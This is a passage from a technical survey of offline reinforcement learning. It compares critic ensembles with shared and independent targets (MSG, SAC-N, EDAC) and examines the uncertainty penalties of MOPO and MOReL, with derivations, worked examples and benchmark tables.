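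### Where the penalty enters

With a shared target, the algorithm combines the critics' estimates at the next state, subtracts the penalty and trains every critic towards the result:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\bar{Q}_{\theta'}(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma_{\theta'}(s',a')\right).$$

SAC-N and EDAC use the minimum over critics instead of the term in brackets. With independent targets, critic $i$ uses only its own estimate:

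$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a').$$

With independent targets, a critic that overestimates the value of the policy's action in $s'$ also comes to overestimate the action that leads to $s'$, and the error propagates back one step at a time. Each critic has different errors, so the spread of their estimates at an early state includes uncertainty about everything that follows.

When critics share a target, disagreement at $s'$ lowers the value they all learn for the previous state. Their disagreement at the previous state then comes only from how differently they extrapolate from nearby data.

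Shared targets are still in use. *GEM* (2026), an offline method, trains all its critics towards one target and takes their minimum as a conservative estimate.

### Theorem 3.1 step by step

The theorem compares shared and independent targets for a fixed, deterministic policy and a fixed dataset with no terminal states. In each round, the algorithm computes targets and fits every critic to them completely. The critics are infinitely wide neural networks, which behave during training like linear models with fixed features.

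Let $X$ hold the dataset's state-action pairs, $R$ their rewards, and $X'$ the pairs $(s',\pi(s'))$ that follow them. A matrix $C$ turns targets at $X$ into predictions at $X'$:

$$C = \Theta(X',X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights. At infinite width, every critic has the same kernel.

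**Fit the critics once.** After critic $i$ has fitted targets $Y$, its predictions at the next pairs are

$$Q_i(X') = CY + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = Q_i^{(0)}(X') - C\,Q_i^{(0)}(X),$$

where $Q_i^{(0)}$ is the critic before training. The deviation $\epsilon_i$ is what remains of the random initial weights, and it averages zero across critics.

**Repeat with independent targets.** Each critic substitutes its own predictions into its next targets, $Y_i = R + \gamma Q_i(X')$. After many rounds,

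$$Q_i(X') = B(CR + \epsilon_i), \qquad B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$$

The series converges if $\gamma\|C\|<1$. The matrix $B$ carries each critic's deviation through time, and the spread comes afterward:

$$\text{penalty}_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(B\epsilon_i)^2\right]}.$$

**Repeat with shared targets.** All critics now fit the same $Y$, so they differ only by $\epsilon_i$, however many rounds they train. Their spread is always $\sigma_\epsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i^2]}$. The algorithm subtracts it from the targets in every round, and $B$ carries the subtraction through time:

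$$\text{penalty}_{\text{shared}} = B\,\sigma_\epsilon.$$

Squares and square roots apply to each entry separately. Both kinds of target start from the same unpenalized estimate, $BCR$. The independent penalty cannot be negative because it is a square root, but the shared penalty can be negative because $B$ may have negative entries. Subtracting a negative penalty adds a bonus to the target.

Negative entries come from extrapolation. A straight line through the values at 0 and 1 predicts $2Q(1)-Q(0)$ at 2, so lowering the value at 0 raises the prediction at 2.

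A small example has two transitions and $\gamma=0.9$. The deviations have a standard deviation of 1 at the first next pair and 2 at the second. Lowering the second transition's target by 1 raises the prediction at the first next pair by 1, and $C$ has no other nonzero entries. The shared penalty lowers the second transition's target by $0.9\times2=1.8$, which raises the prediction at the first next pair by 1.8. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1 there leaves the pessimistic estimate 0.8 above the estimate with no penalty.

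With independent targets, a critic's deviation at the first next pair is $\epsilon_1 - 0.9\,\epsilon_2$. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+0.81\times4}\approx2.06$, so the estimate falls by about 2.06.

The theorem covers targets that subtract one standard deviation, but the argument extends to SAC-N's minimum. Infinitely wide critics have normally distributed deviations, so the expected shared penalty becomes $c(N)\,B\sigma_\epsilon$, which has the same sign as in the theorem.

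### How often a bonus appears

Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that the bonus can occur outside the infinite-width limit by computing the shared penalty for linear critics on random data. States and actions each had 30 components, and the dataset held five episodes of five steps. Each next state was a new random draw, and the policy repeated in $s'$ the action that the behavior policy had taken in $s$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, ran the simulation 1,000 times and discarded runs with $\gamma\|C\|\ge1$. In 221 of the remaining runs, the penalty became a bonus for at least one next state-action pair.

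The simulation shows that a bonus is easy to produce, but not that it matters in practice. A run counts if even one of its 25 pairs is affected, and there is no actor to exploit the bonus. With 60 input components and 25 transitions, the critics also extrapolate almost everywhere.

In a second toy problem, an agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. The researchers deleted all data from the middle third and evaluated a policy that always steps right. Uncertainty should be small to the right of the gap, grow toward the left across it, and stay high on the left side, where the policy still has to cross the gap. An ensemble of 64 critics with independent targets produced roughly this pattern. But shared targets also seemed to approximate the lower bound well, so they don't fail on every problem.

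The same line problem raises a doubt about the infinite-width assumption. When the researchers widened the networks from 32 to 32,768 units under the theorem's parameterization, the critics' spread became very small. They think this is probably because such networks stop learning features from the data. Under a parameterization that preserves feature learning, even the widest networks kept the desired pattern. The theorem therefore describes a limit in which the ensemble loses much of its value as a measure of uncertainty.

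### MSG's losses

MSG trains its critics on independent targets and adds a term borrowed from CQL:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-y_i\right)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\right]\right)\right).$$

The term with $\alpha$ lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the dataset's actions, whether or not the critics disagree. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight of SAC's entropy bonus. The actor maximizes the lower confidence bound

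$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\bar{Q}(s,a)-\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\right].$$

The original paper writes $\beta$ as a negative number and adds the spread, which is equivalent. Its D4RL experiments used only $\beta=4$ and $\beta=8$. Unlike SAC-N's coefficient, $\beta$ does not depend on the number of critics.

### AntMaze

On AntMaze, the critics must propagate value back from the goal over hundreds of steps. The table compares MSG with CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns without evaluating actions outside the dataset.

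| Dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The CQL and IQL scores in the table come from earlier papers. The MSG scores are five-run averages for the best of eight combinations of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ on each dataset, and this selection favors MSG somewhat. MSG's lead over IQL on the large mazes is probably too big to be due to tuning alone.

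On large-play, the best setting with 64 critics was $\beta=8$ and $\alpha=0$, so all the explicit pessimism came from disagreement. With four critics, $\alpha=0.5$ worked best, and performance was more sensitive to the settings.

Ghasemipour and colleagues then gave the same ensemble shared targets, a change of two lines of code. One version used the lower confidence bound as its target, and the other used the minimum. Both failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. They ran each setting only twice, but Nikulin and colleagues also failed to score above zero on AntMaze with SAC-N or EDAC, which supports the result.

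It is less clear that the optimistic bonus caused the failure, because *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) gives the opposite explanation, that shared targets on AntMaze tend to be too pessimistic.

Theorem 3.1 allows for this as well. If $B$ has no negative entries, the shared penalty is always at least as large as the independent one, because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations. Imagine a long path on which each step adds a deviation with standard deviation $\sigma$, and take $\gamma=0.99$. The shared penalty adds these up to $\sigma/(1-\gamma)=100\,\sigma$. With independent targets, uncorrelated deviations partly cancel, and the spread is only

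$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\approx7\,\sigma.$$

If the shared version also used $\beta=4$, its penalty would be $400\,\sigma$, compared with $28\,\sigma$ for MSG. A penalty that large could easily outweigh a distant reward, so a fair test of shared targets would need to include much smaller values of $\beta$.

The critics should overestimate the policy's return if the bonus is the cause, and underestimate it badly if the cause is excessive pessimism. Returns alone cannot show which explanation is correct. The calculation supports excessive pessimism, although it assumes that deviations along the path are uncorrelated.

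Small ensembles can still help in mazes if something else also constrains the policy. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two-critic ensembles as standard in offline actor-critic methods. In its experiments, two strong baselines, FQL and ReBRAC, performed worse on a large AntMaze task with one critic instead of two. Both also keep the policy near the dataset's actions, so not all of their pessimism comes from the critics.

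### The conflict over large ensembles on Gym

On the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, MSG was competitive with CQL, and increasing its critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. The shared confidence bound with four critics did worse than a single critic. The paper gives inconsistent results for the shared minimum with four critics, reporting performance level with MSG in the main text but much worse in the appendix. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets.

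This seems to contradict An and colleagues, whose SAC-N also trains on a shared minimum and did best on Hopper with hundreds of critics. Both groups trained three-layer networks for 3 million steps on version 2 of the datasets, so none of these can explain the conflict. Their appendices do show other differences:

| | Ghasemipour and colleagues | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | 4 or 64 for every robot | Chosen by dataset: 10 on HalfCheetah, 20 or 100 on Walker2d, 200 or 500 on Hopper |
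| Further pessimism | CQL-style term with weight $\alpha$ | None |
| Entropy bonus | Not in MSG's losses | In the target and the actor's objective |
| Start of training | 50,000 steps of behavior cloning for MSG and CQL | No cloning phase |
| Runs per setting | 2 | 4 |

The number of critics probably explains part of the conflict, because the same ensemble size can be too large for one robot and too small for another. On HalfCheetah, 64 critics is more than six times the number An and colleagues selected. On hopper-medium, 64 may be too few, since SAC-N failed there with 50.

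The CQL-style term is the other likely cause, since CQL got worse when An and colleagues gave it many more critics. But if the hyperparameter search for the shared-minimum method included $\alpha=0$, which removes the term, as the search for MSG did, the term cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence against shared targets is therefore much weaker on Gym than on AntMaze. SAC-N's results show that a shared minimum can work well on Gym when the number of critics suits the dataset.

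### When independent critics are not enough

MSG still needed the CQL-style term on some datasets. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the term can be necessary when the data are narrow, such as expert demonstrations alone. If the data contain no bad actions, the critics have no examples from which to infer what those actions are worth, and independent targets cannot supply that information.

The term also helped on Hopper and Walker2d, where the authors think chaotic dynamics make small departures from the data harmful. CQL and F-BRC, another method that keeps the policy near the data, were less sensitive to their settings on these robots than MSG. For a new dataset, the authors recommend starting with $\beta$ at 4, 8 or higher and searching for a suitable $\alpha$, which may be zero.

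Disagreement was therefore most useful on varied data such as AntMaze's, where the best values of $\alpha$, the weight on a penalty that ignores disagreement, were small or zero. On such data, setting $\alpha$ too high hurt performance more than setting it to zero, except with a single critic. On expert data, MSG relied partly on this penalty, so good scores there are weak evidence of the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

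### Ensembles that share weights

With 64 separate critics, MSG completed training steps at 11 percent of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three cheaper designs from supervised learning:

- In a **multi-head** network, all critics share every layer except the last, which has one output per critic.
- A **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) network takes $N$ copies of the input side by side and returns $N$ predictions. Only the first and last layers differ from those of an ordinary network.
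- In a **batch ensemble**, all critics share one weight matrix per layer, and each critic rescales its rows and columns with two vectors of its own.

With 64 critics, these designs ran at 88, 61 and 29 percent of the single critic's speed. Batch ensembles performed best of the three on Gym. On AntMaze, all three failed for most settings with either 4 or 64 critics, even though they used MSG's independent targets. A plausible reason is that each critic's update changes weights that the other critics also use, so the critics' errors cannot develop separately.

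Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report much better results with almost the same construction as a batch ensemble. Critic $k$ uses the weights

$$W_k = W\circ(v_k s_k^\top),$$

where $W$ is the shared matrix, $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the critic's own vectors, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The vectors start with random signs to make the critics differ. On hopper-medium, 1,000 training steps took 17.8 seconds, compared with 103 for PBRL, which trains separate critics.

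The rank-one network performs about as well as a properly tuned EDAC and needs less computation. It averaged 83.6 on 15 Gym-MuJoCo datasets, and EDAC's original scores average 82.9 on the same datasets. EDAC averaged only 71.2 when the two methods were compared directly, but that comparison gave it ten critics, while its original experiments used 50 on Hopper.

This is compatible with the failure of batch ensembles on AntMaze, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only on Gym, where batch ensembles had already worked well. They also trained all critics on a shared minimum rather than independent targets, and added a term to the actor's objective that rewards assigning high probability to the dataset's actions. They found this term crucial on expert data such as walker2d-expert, where training was highly unstable without it. MSG similarly needed $\alpha$ on narrow data.

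Nguyen and colleagues claim that their network matches the uncertainty estimates of a full ensemble. Their direct evidence is a one-dimensional regression task in which the predictions spread apart outside the training range. Their test of ensemble size on walker2d-medium-expert suggests that the two are not equivalent:

| Critics | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.19 | 92.9 | 112.8 | 23 | 0.4 |
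| Average estimate | $3\times10^{11}$ | 410 | 373 | $-5\times10^{6}$ | $-2\times10^{12}$ |

By Royston's formula, going from 10 to 15 critics adds only about 0.2 standard deviations to the penalty, but feedback through the target could amplify this increase until the value estimates collapse. If the spread stays at a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of a negative estimate's size and rewards are ignored, each round of bootstrapping multiplies the estimate by $\gamma(1+c(N)\kappa)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate becomes more negative without limit once $c(N)\kappa$ exceeds about 0.01, and a few extra critics can be enough to push it past that value.

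SAC-N scored 116.7 on the same dataset with 20 separate networks. Both algorithms use a shared minimum, though they differ in other ways. The separate networks remained stable at a size where the rank-one network collapsed.

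## Penalties on disagreement between dynamics models in MOPO and MOReL

Critics in the methods above train toward targets that consist mostly of other estimates. A dynamics model instead learns to predict the next states and rewards recorded in the dataset, so its errors never enter its own targets. Model-based offline learning trains several such models and then trains a policy on transitions that they simulate. SAC-N and its relatives evaluate unfamiliar actions only in states from the dataset, whereas a simulated rollout can also reach unfamiliar states.

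*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) penalizes uncertainty by subtracting an estimate of it from the reward at each simulated step. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends a rollout when the models disagree too much. Both papers prove that a policy's return in the penalized model is at least approximately a lower bound on its true return. The proofs assume that the algorithm can detect where the model is wrong, which neither implementation can guarantee.

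### Learning from simulated steps

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) adapts MBPO, the main baseline in the REDQ experiments, to a fixed dataset:

1. Train seven dynamics models independently and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions. For each state and action, model $i$ outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$.
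2. Draw a starting state from the dataset.
3. Sample an action from the current policy, pick one of the five models at random, and draw the next state and reward from its distribution. Subtract the penalty from the reward and store the transition. Continue for $h$ steps, where $h$ is 1 or 5 in the D4RL experiments.
4. Train SAC's actor and critics on batches of 256 transitions, 5 percent from the dataset and the rest from the simulations. Return to step 2.

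Rollouts are short because errors accumulate when each prediction becomes the input to the next. But the critic still has to estimate the value of the last simulated state, and that estimate can be wrong even if the dynamics model is exact.

A policy can exploit errors in a dynamics model, just as it can in a critic. Suppose the models wrongly predict that a lunge missing from the Hopper dataset keeps the robot upright and moves it forward. The critic learns a high value for the lunge, and the actor chooses it more often. Offline training collects no new data that would show the robot falling, so the error remains, and further training makes the policy rely on it more.

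Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the real return could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. In one Hopper experiment, the model predicted a return of 3,656, but the policy's real return was 2,810.

### MOPO's lower bound

Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned model, with the same reward function. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the policy's expected return in the environment and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model. The effect of a model error at one step is

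$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the return the policy would really earn from $s'$ onward. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes this value.

**Add up the errors.** The telescoping lemma states that

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,G^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

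To prove it, let $W_j$ be the expected return when the first $j$ transitions come from the model and the rest from the environment. Then $W_0=\eta(\pi)$, and $W_j$ approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$ as $j$ grows. Since $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in the source of one transition, their difference is $\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}[G^\pi(s_j,a_j)]$. Summing these differences over $j$ gives the lemma.

**Remove the unknown value function.** Nobody can compute $G^\pi$, because it contains the true $V^\pi$. But if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, $V^\pi$ cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $d(s,a)$ be the largest difference between $\hat T$ and $T$ in the expected value of any function that stays between −1 and 1. It runs from 0 to 2, twice the usual total variation distance. Then

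$$|G^\pi(s,a)| \le c\,d(s,a), \qquad c=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Yu and colleagues also give a version for smooth value functions. If the dynamics are deterministic and $V^\pi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then $c$ can be set to $L$ and $d$ to the distance between the predicted and true next states.

**Penalize the reward.** Assume that the algorithm has an error estimate $u$ with

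$$u(s,a)\ge d(s,a)\quad\text{for every state and action.}$$

Let $\lambda=\gamma c$, and let $\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$ replace the reward. Let $\varepsilon(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ that the policy accumulates in the model. The policy's penalized return is $\tilde\eta(\pi)=\hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$, and the previous steps give $\eta(\pi)\ge\tilde\eta(\pi)$.

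**Compare with another policy.** Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalized return. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\pi)\;=\;\hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\varepsilon(\pi).$$

The factor of 2 arises because the algorithm subtracts $\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$ from the return of $\pi$, and the model may already have underestimated that return by up to the same amount. MOPO's policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that accumulates little penalty. The behavior policy should be one of these, since the models were trained on its data. A better policy also qualifies if it stays where $u$ is small, even if it takes actions that are not in the data.

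The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the theory sets $\lambda$ to 99. If $u$ is 0.01 at every step, $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is 1 and the bound allows a loss of 198, which is nearly the whole range of possible returns, from −100 to 100.

### The assumption about model error

The proof assumes that $u$ is at least as large as the true model error at every state and action, though it needs this only for those that $\hat\pi$ and the comparison policy visit in the model. An estimate that is right on average is not enough, because training searches for a $\hat\pi$ with high penalized reward, which can lead it to places where $u$ is too small. If $u$ falls short of the error by $e$ at each step that $\hat\pi$ takes, the supposed lower bound can exceed the true return by up to $\lambda e/(1-\gamma)$.

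A penalty can satisfy the assumption and still be useless. Since $d$ never exceeds 2, the constant $u=2$ satisfies it everywhere. The lower bound would then hold, but subtracting the same amount at every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the algorithm would choose the same policy as with no penalty. A good penalty has to be small where the model is accurate as well as large where it is not.

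Pessimistic value iteration applies the same argument to value functions. Its update, as He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for a variant called VI-LCB, is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

If $b$ is at least as large as the error that the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$ cause in the last term, the estimate never exceeds what the resulting policy really earns. PBRL's theorem makes the same demand of its penalty. With finite lists of states and actions, one can construct a valid $b$ from counts. In one version, the main term is proportional to

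$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{\hat P}(V)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. Randomness in the next state raises the penalty, but more data always brings it down.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based methods achieve statistically optimal performance offline in this finite setting. The data must still cover the states that a good policy visits. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) points out that where coverage fails completely, no algorithm can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. Neural dynamics models have no counts to use, so MOPO needs a substitute.

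### What MOPO subtracts

The reward that MOPO computes is

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\max_{i}\left\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\right\|_F,$$

where $\hat r$ is the mean predicted reward and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Yu and colleagues describe this norm as the model's standard deviation. It is each model's own estimate of how noisy the next state is, and MOPO takes the largest in the ensemble. The means $\mu_i$ do not appear. Five models could predict five very different next states without changing the penalty.

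MOPO therefore does not penalize disagreement, although writers often say it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, describes MOPO-style penalties as epistemic uncertainty estimated from ensemble disagreement. Yu and colleagues wanted their penalty to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". The lower bound does not cover this penalty because the predicted noise is not guaranteed to be at least as large as the model's error.

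Penalizing predicted variance might still work on D4RL because MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic. Near the data, training pushes a model's predicted variance towards the average squared error of its mean prediction. Most of this error must come from the model rather than from randomness in the environment, so the predicted variance measures how badly the model fits. Away from the data, however, training does not determine the predicted variance.

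### MOReL's HALT state

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the algorithm can guarantee that the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$ for that pair is at most $\alpha$. An unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. Kidambi and colleagues call the result a pessimistic MDP (Markov decision process, an environment with states, actions and rewards).

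Let $\eta_p(\pi)$ be the return in this pessimistic model with $\kappa=R_{\max}$, the largest reward in absolute size. If the distribution of starting states is known, Theorem 1 gives

$$\eta(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha-\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right]\;\le\;\eta_p(\pi)\;\le\;\eta(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\tau$ is the time at which the policy first takes an unknown pair in the real environment. On known pairs, one can match the model's next state to the environment's with probability at least $1-\alpha$ per step, and the terms with $\alpha$ bound the effect of a mismatch. HALT can only lower the return because no real reward is below $-R_{\max}$. Once the agent has halted, the pessimistic return can fall behind the real one by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by $\gamma^\tau$.

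With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, a good policy that first enters unknown territory after 100 steps can lose up to 73 in the pessimistic model, compared with at most 1.3 if it first enters after 500 steps. The terms with $\alpha$ equal $19{,}800\,\alpha$, so they are far more restrictive. Above an $\alpha$ of about 0.01, the upper bound is too large to exclude any possible value.

Kidambi and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid losing performance to missing data. They construct a chain of states in which the dataset never includes the right actions, so any offline algorithm has to guess at each state. On this chain, no method can improve on MOReL's dependence on coverage by more than a logarithmic factor.

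In practice, MOReL measures the largest distance between the mean predictions of any two of its four models:

$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\left\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\right\|_2.$$

MOReL ends a rollout with a large negative reward if the disagreement between its models exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average disagreement on the dataset plus a tuned number of standard deviations. The theorem requires a guarantee of accuracy, which agreement between four models does not provide, because models can share an error, as critics can.

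The hard cutoff also treats all unknown state-action pairs alike. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is better in principle because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to states near the training data.

### One decision under both penalties

Suppose an agent moves once along a line and its reward is the position it reaches. Three models each predict the outcomes of three actions. Action A is familiar and safe, B is unfamiliar, and C is familiar but its outcome is very random.

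| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predictions of the three models | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.5, 3.0, 5.5 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Noise predicted by each model (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| True average reward | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average predicted reward | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MOPO's penalized reward, $\lambda=1$ | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| MOReL's reward, threshold 1, penalty −10 | 1.0 | −10 | 2.0 |

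MOPO chooses B, the worst action, because each model predicts low variance for it. B's penalized reward of 2.8 is above its true reward of 0.5, so it isn't a lower bound. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty on B would have to be at least 2.5 to make it one. MOReL rejects B and chooses C, the best action.

One could also penalize the total standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. Its square is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that ensemble variance blends aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in this way. The penalties for A, B and C would be 0.13, 2.05 and 1.50. No value of $\lambda$ would make C the best choice, because a small $\lambda$ leaves B ranked first and any $\lambda$ large enough to reject B also puts C below A.

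Noise matters much less to pessimistic value iteration. If the data contained 10,000 examples of C, the standard error of its average reward would be $1.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.015$. But if all three models had predicted 3.0 for B with little noise, neither MOPO nor MOReL would have detected the error.

### Scores in 2020

MOPO and MOReL were both tested on the same 12 D4RL datasets. The table gives averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d for each kind of data. MBPO is the unpenalized method, and CQL is pessimistic but uses no model.

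| Data | Behavior cloning | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
| medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| medium-replay | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 90.7 |
| All 12 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

These scores are mainly of historical interest and are not comparable with those of SAC-N and EDAC. Behavior cloning scored 29.0 on hopper-medium in MOPO's comparison but 54.1 in An and colleagues' experiments, so the conditions must have differed.

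Even without a penalty, MBPO's average score was far higher than ordinary SAC's 4.1. Simulating the outcome of an unfamiliar action evidently works better than letting a critic extrapolate its value. MOPO's penalty helped on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was hopper-medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and behavior cloning 111.9. Yu and colleagues suspect that MOPO does poorly on the medium datasets because their actions lack variety, which makes it hard to learn a model that generalizes.

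Comparing MOReL with MOPO doesn't show how much of MOReL's lead comes from its use of disagreement, because MOReL also simulates up to 400 or 500 steps at a time and improves its policy with natural policy gradient rather than SAC.

### Ablations of the penalty

MOPO's ablation comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect, because Yu and colleagues changed only what the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Two of their four tasks use data recorded for a different purpose. In halfcheetah-jump, the data comes from a robot that learned to run, and the new reward also increases with height. In ant-angle, the robot learned to walk straight ahead and now has to walk at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns over six runs.

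| Penalty | halfcheetah-medium-replay | walker2d-medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between means | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

On the two D4RL tasks, predicted noise and disagreement were interchangeable, and on halfcheetah-medium-replay each changed the average return by less than 1 percent. Both made a large difference on the new tasks, where predicted noise did somewhat better than disagreement. Averaging the predicted noise over the ensemble instead of taking the maximum made little difference.

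The last row uses the actual distance between predicted and true next states, which only a simulator can provide. Its results are close to MOPO's, and slightly worse on halfcheetah-jump. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO estimates uncertainty well. The results are equally consistent with a rough penalty being enough to train the policy, in which case a good score is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the penalty with the model's error at individual state-action pairs.

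MOPO beat the best episode in the data on both new tasks. On halfcheetah-jump, it earned 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode. These results are stronger evidence of useful generalization than the D4RL scores, because imitation could not have produced them. The rollouts on these two tasks used random actions, which Yu and colleagues found worked better than the policy's. But when the ant had to walk at 60 degrees, MOPO's average return was 841, about the same as the average episode in the data, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

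MOReL's ablation on Hopper compares the return predicted by the pessimistic model with the return the policy earned. The threshold is a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

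The predicted return was below the true return at thresholds up to 1 and above it at higher thresholds. The threshold where the two nearly matched also produced the best policy. Few papers on critic ensembles compare their estimates with true returns this directly.

The match at 1 is weak evidence that disagreement identified the right pairs. The model underestimated the return by more than a third at the strictest threshold, and loosening the threshold turned this into an overestimate, so some setting in between had to be nearly exact either way. Kidambi and colleagues also set their hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment, which an offline learner cannot do. The size of the negative reward mattered little on these robots because ending the episode already cut off further positive rewards.

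### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

COMBO (2021), whose authors include people from both the MOPO and MOReL teams, abandoned the uncertainty estimate. He's survey summarizes the reason: such estimates can be inaccurate and hard to obtain. COMBO trains a critic on real and simulated transitions and adds

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

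to its loss, where $\rho$ is a distribution over simulated pairs. This is the CQL-style term that MSG borrowed, applied to states from the model as well as from the data. COMBO comes with a guarantee of improvement over the behavior policy, but it gives up the ability to tell accurate simulations from inaccurate ones. Under this term, a rollout that the model predicts perfectly loses value just as a bad one does.

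RAMBO (2022) makes the dynamics model itself pessimistic. Its model minimizes

$$\lambda V_\phi^\pi-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\hat T_\phi(s',r|s,a)\right],$$

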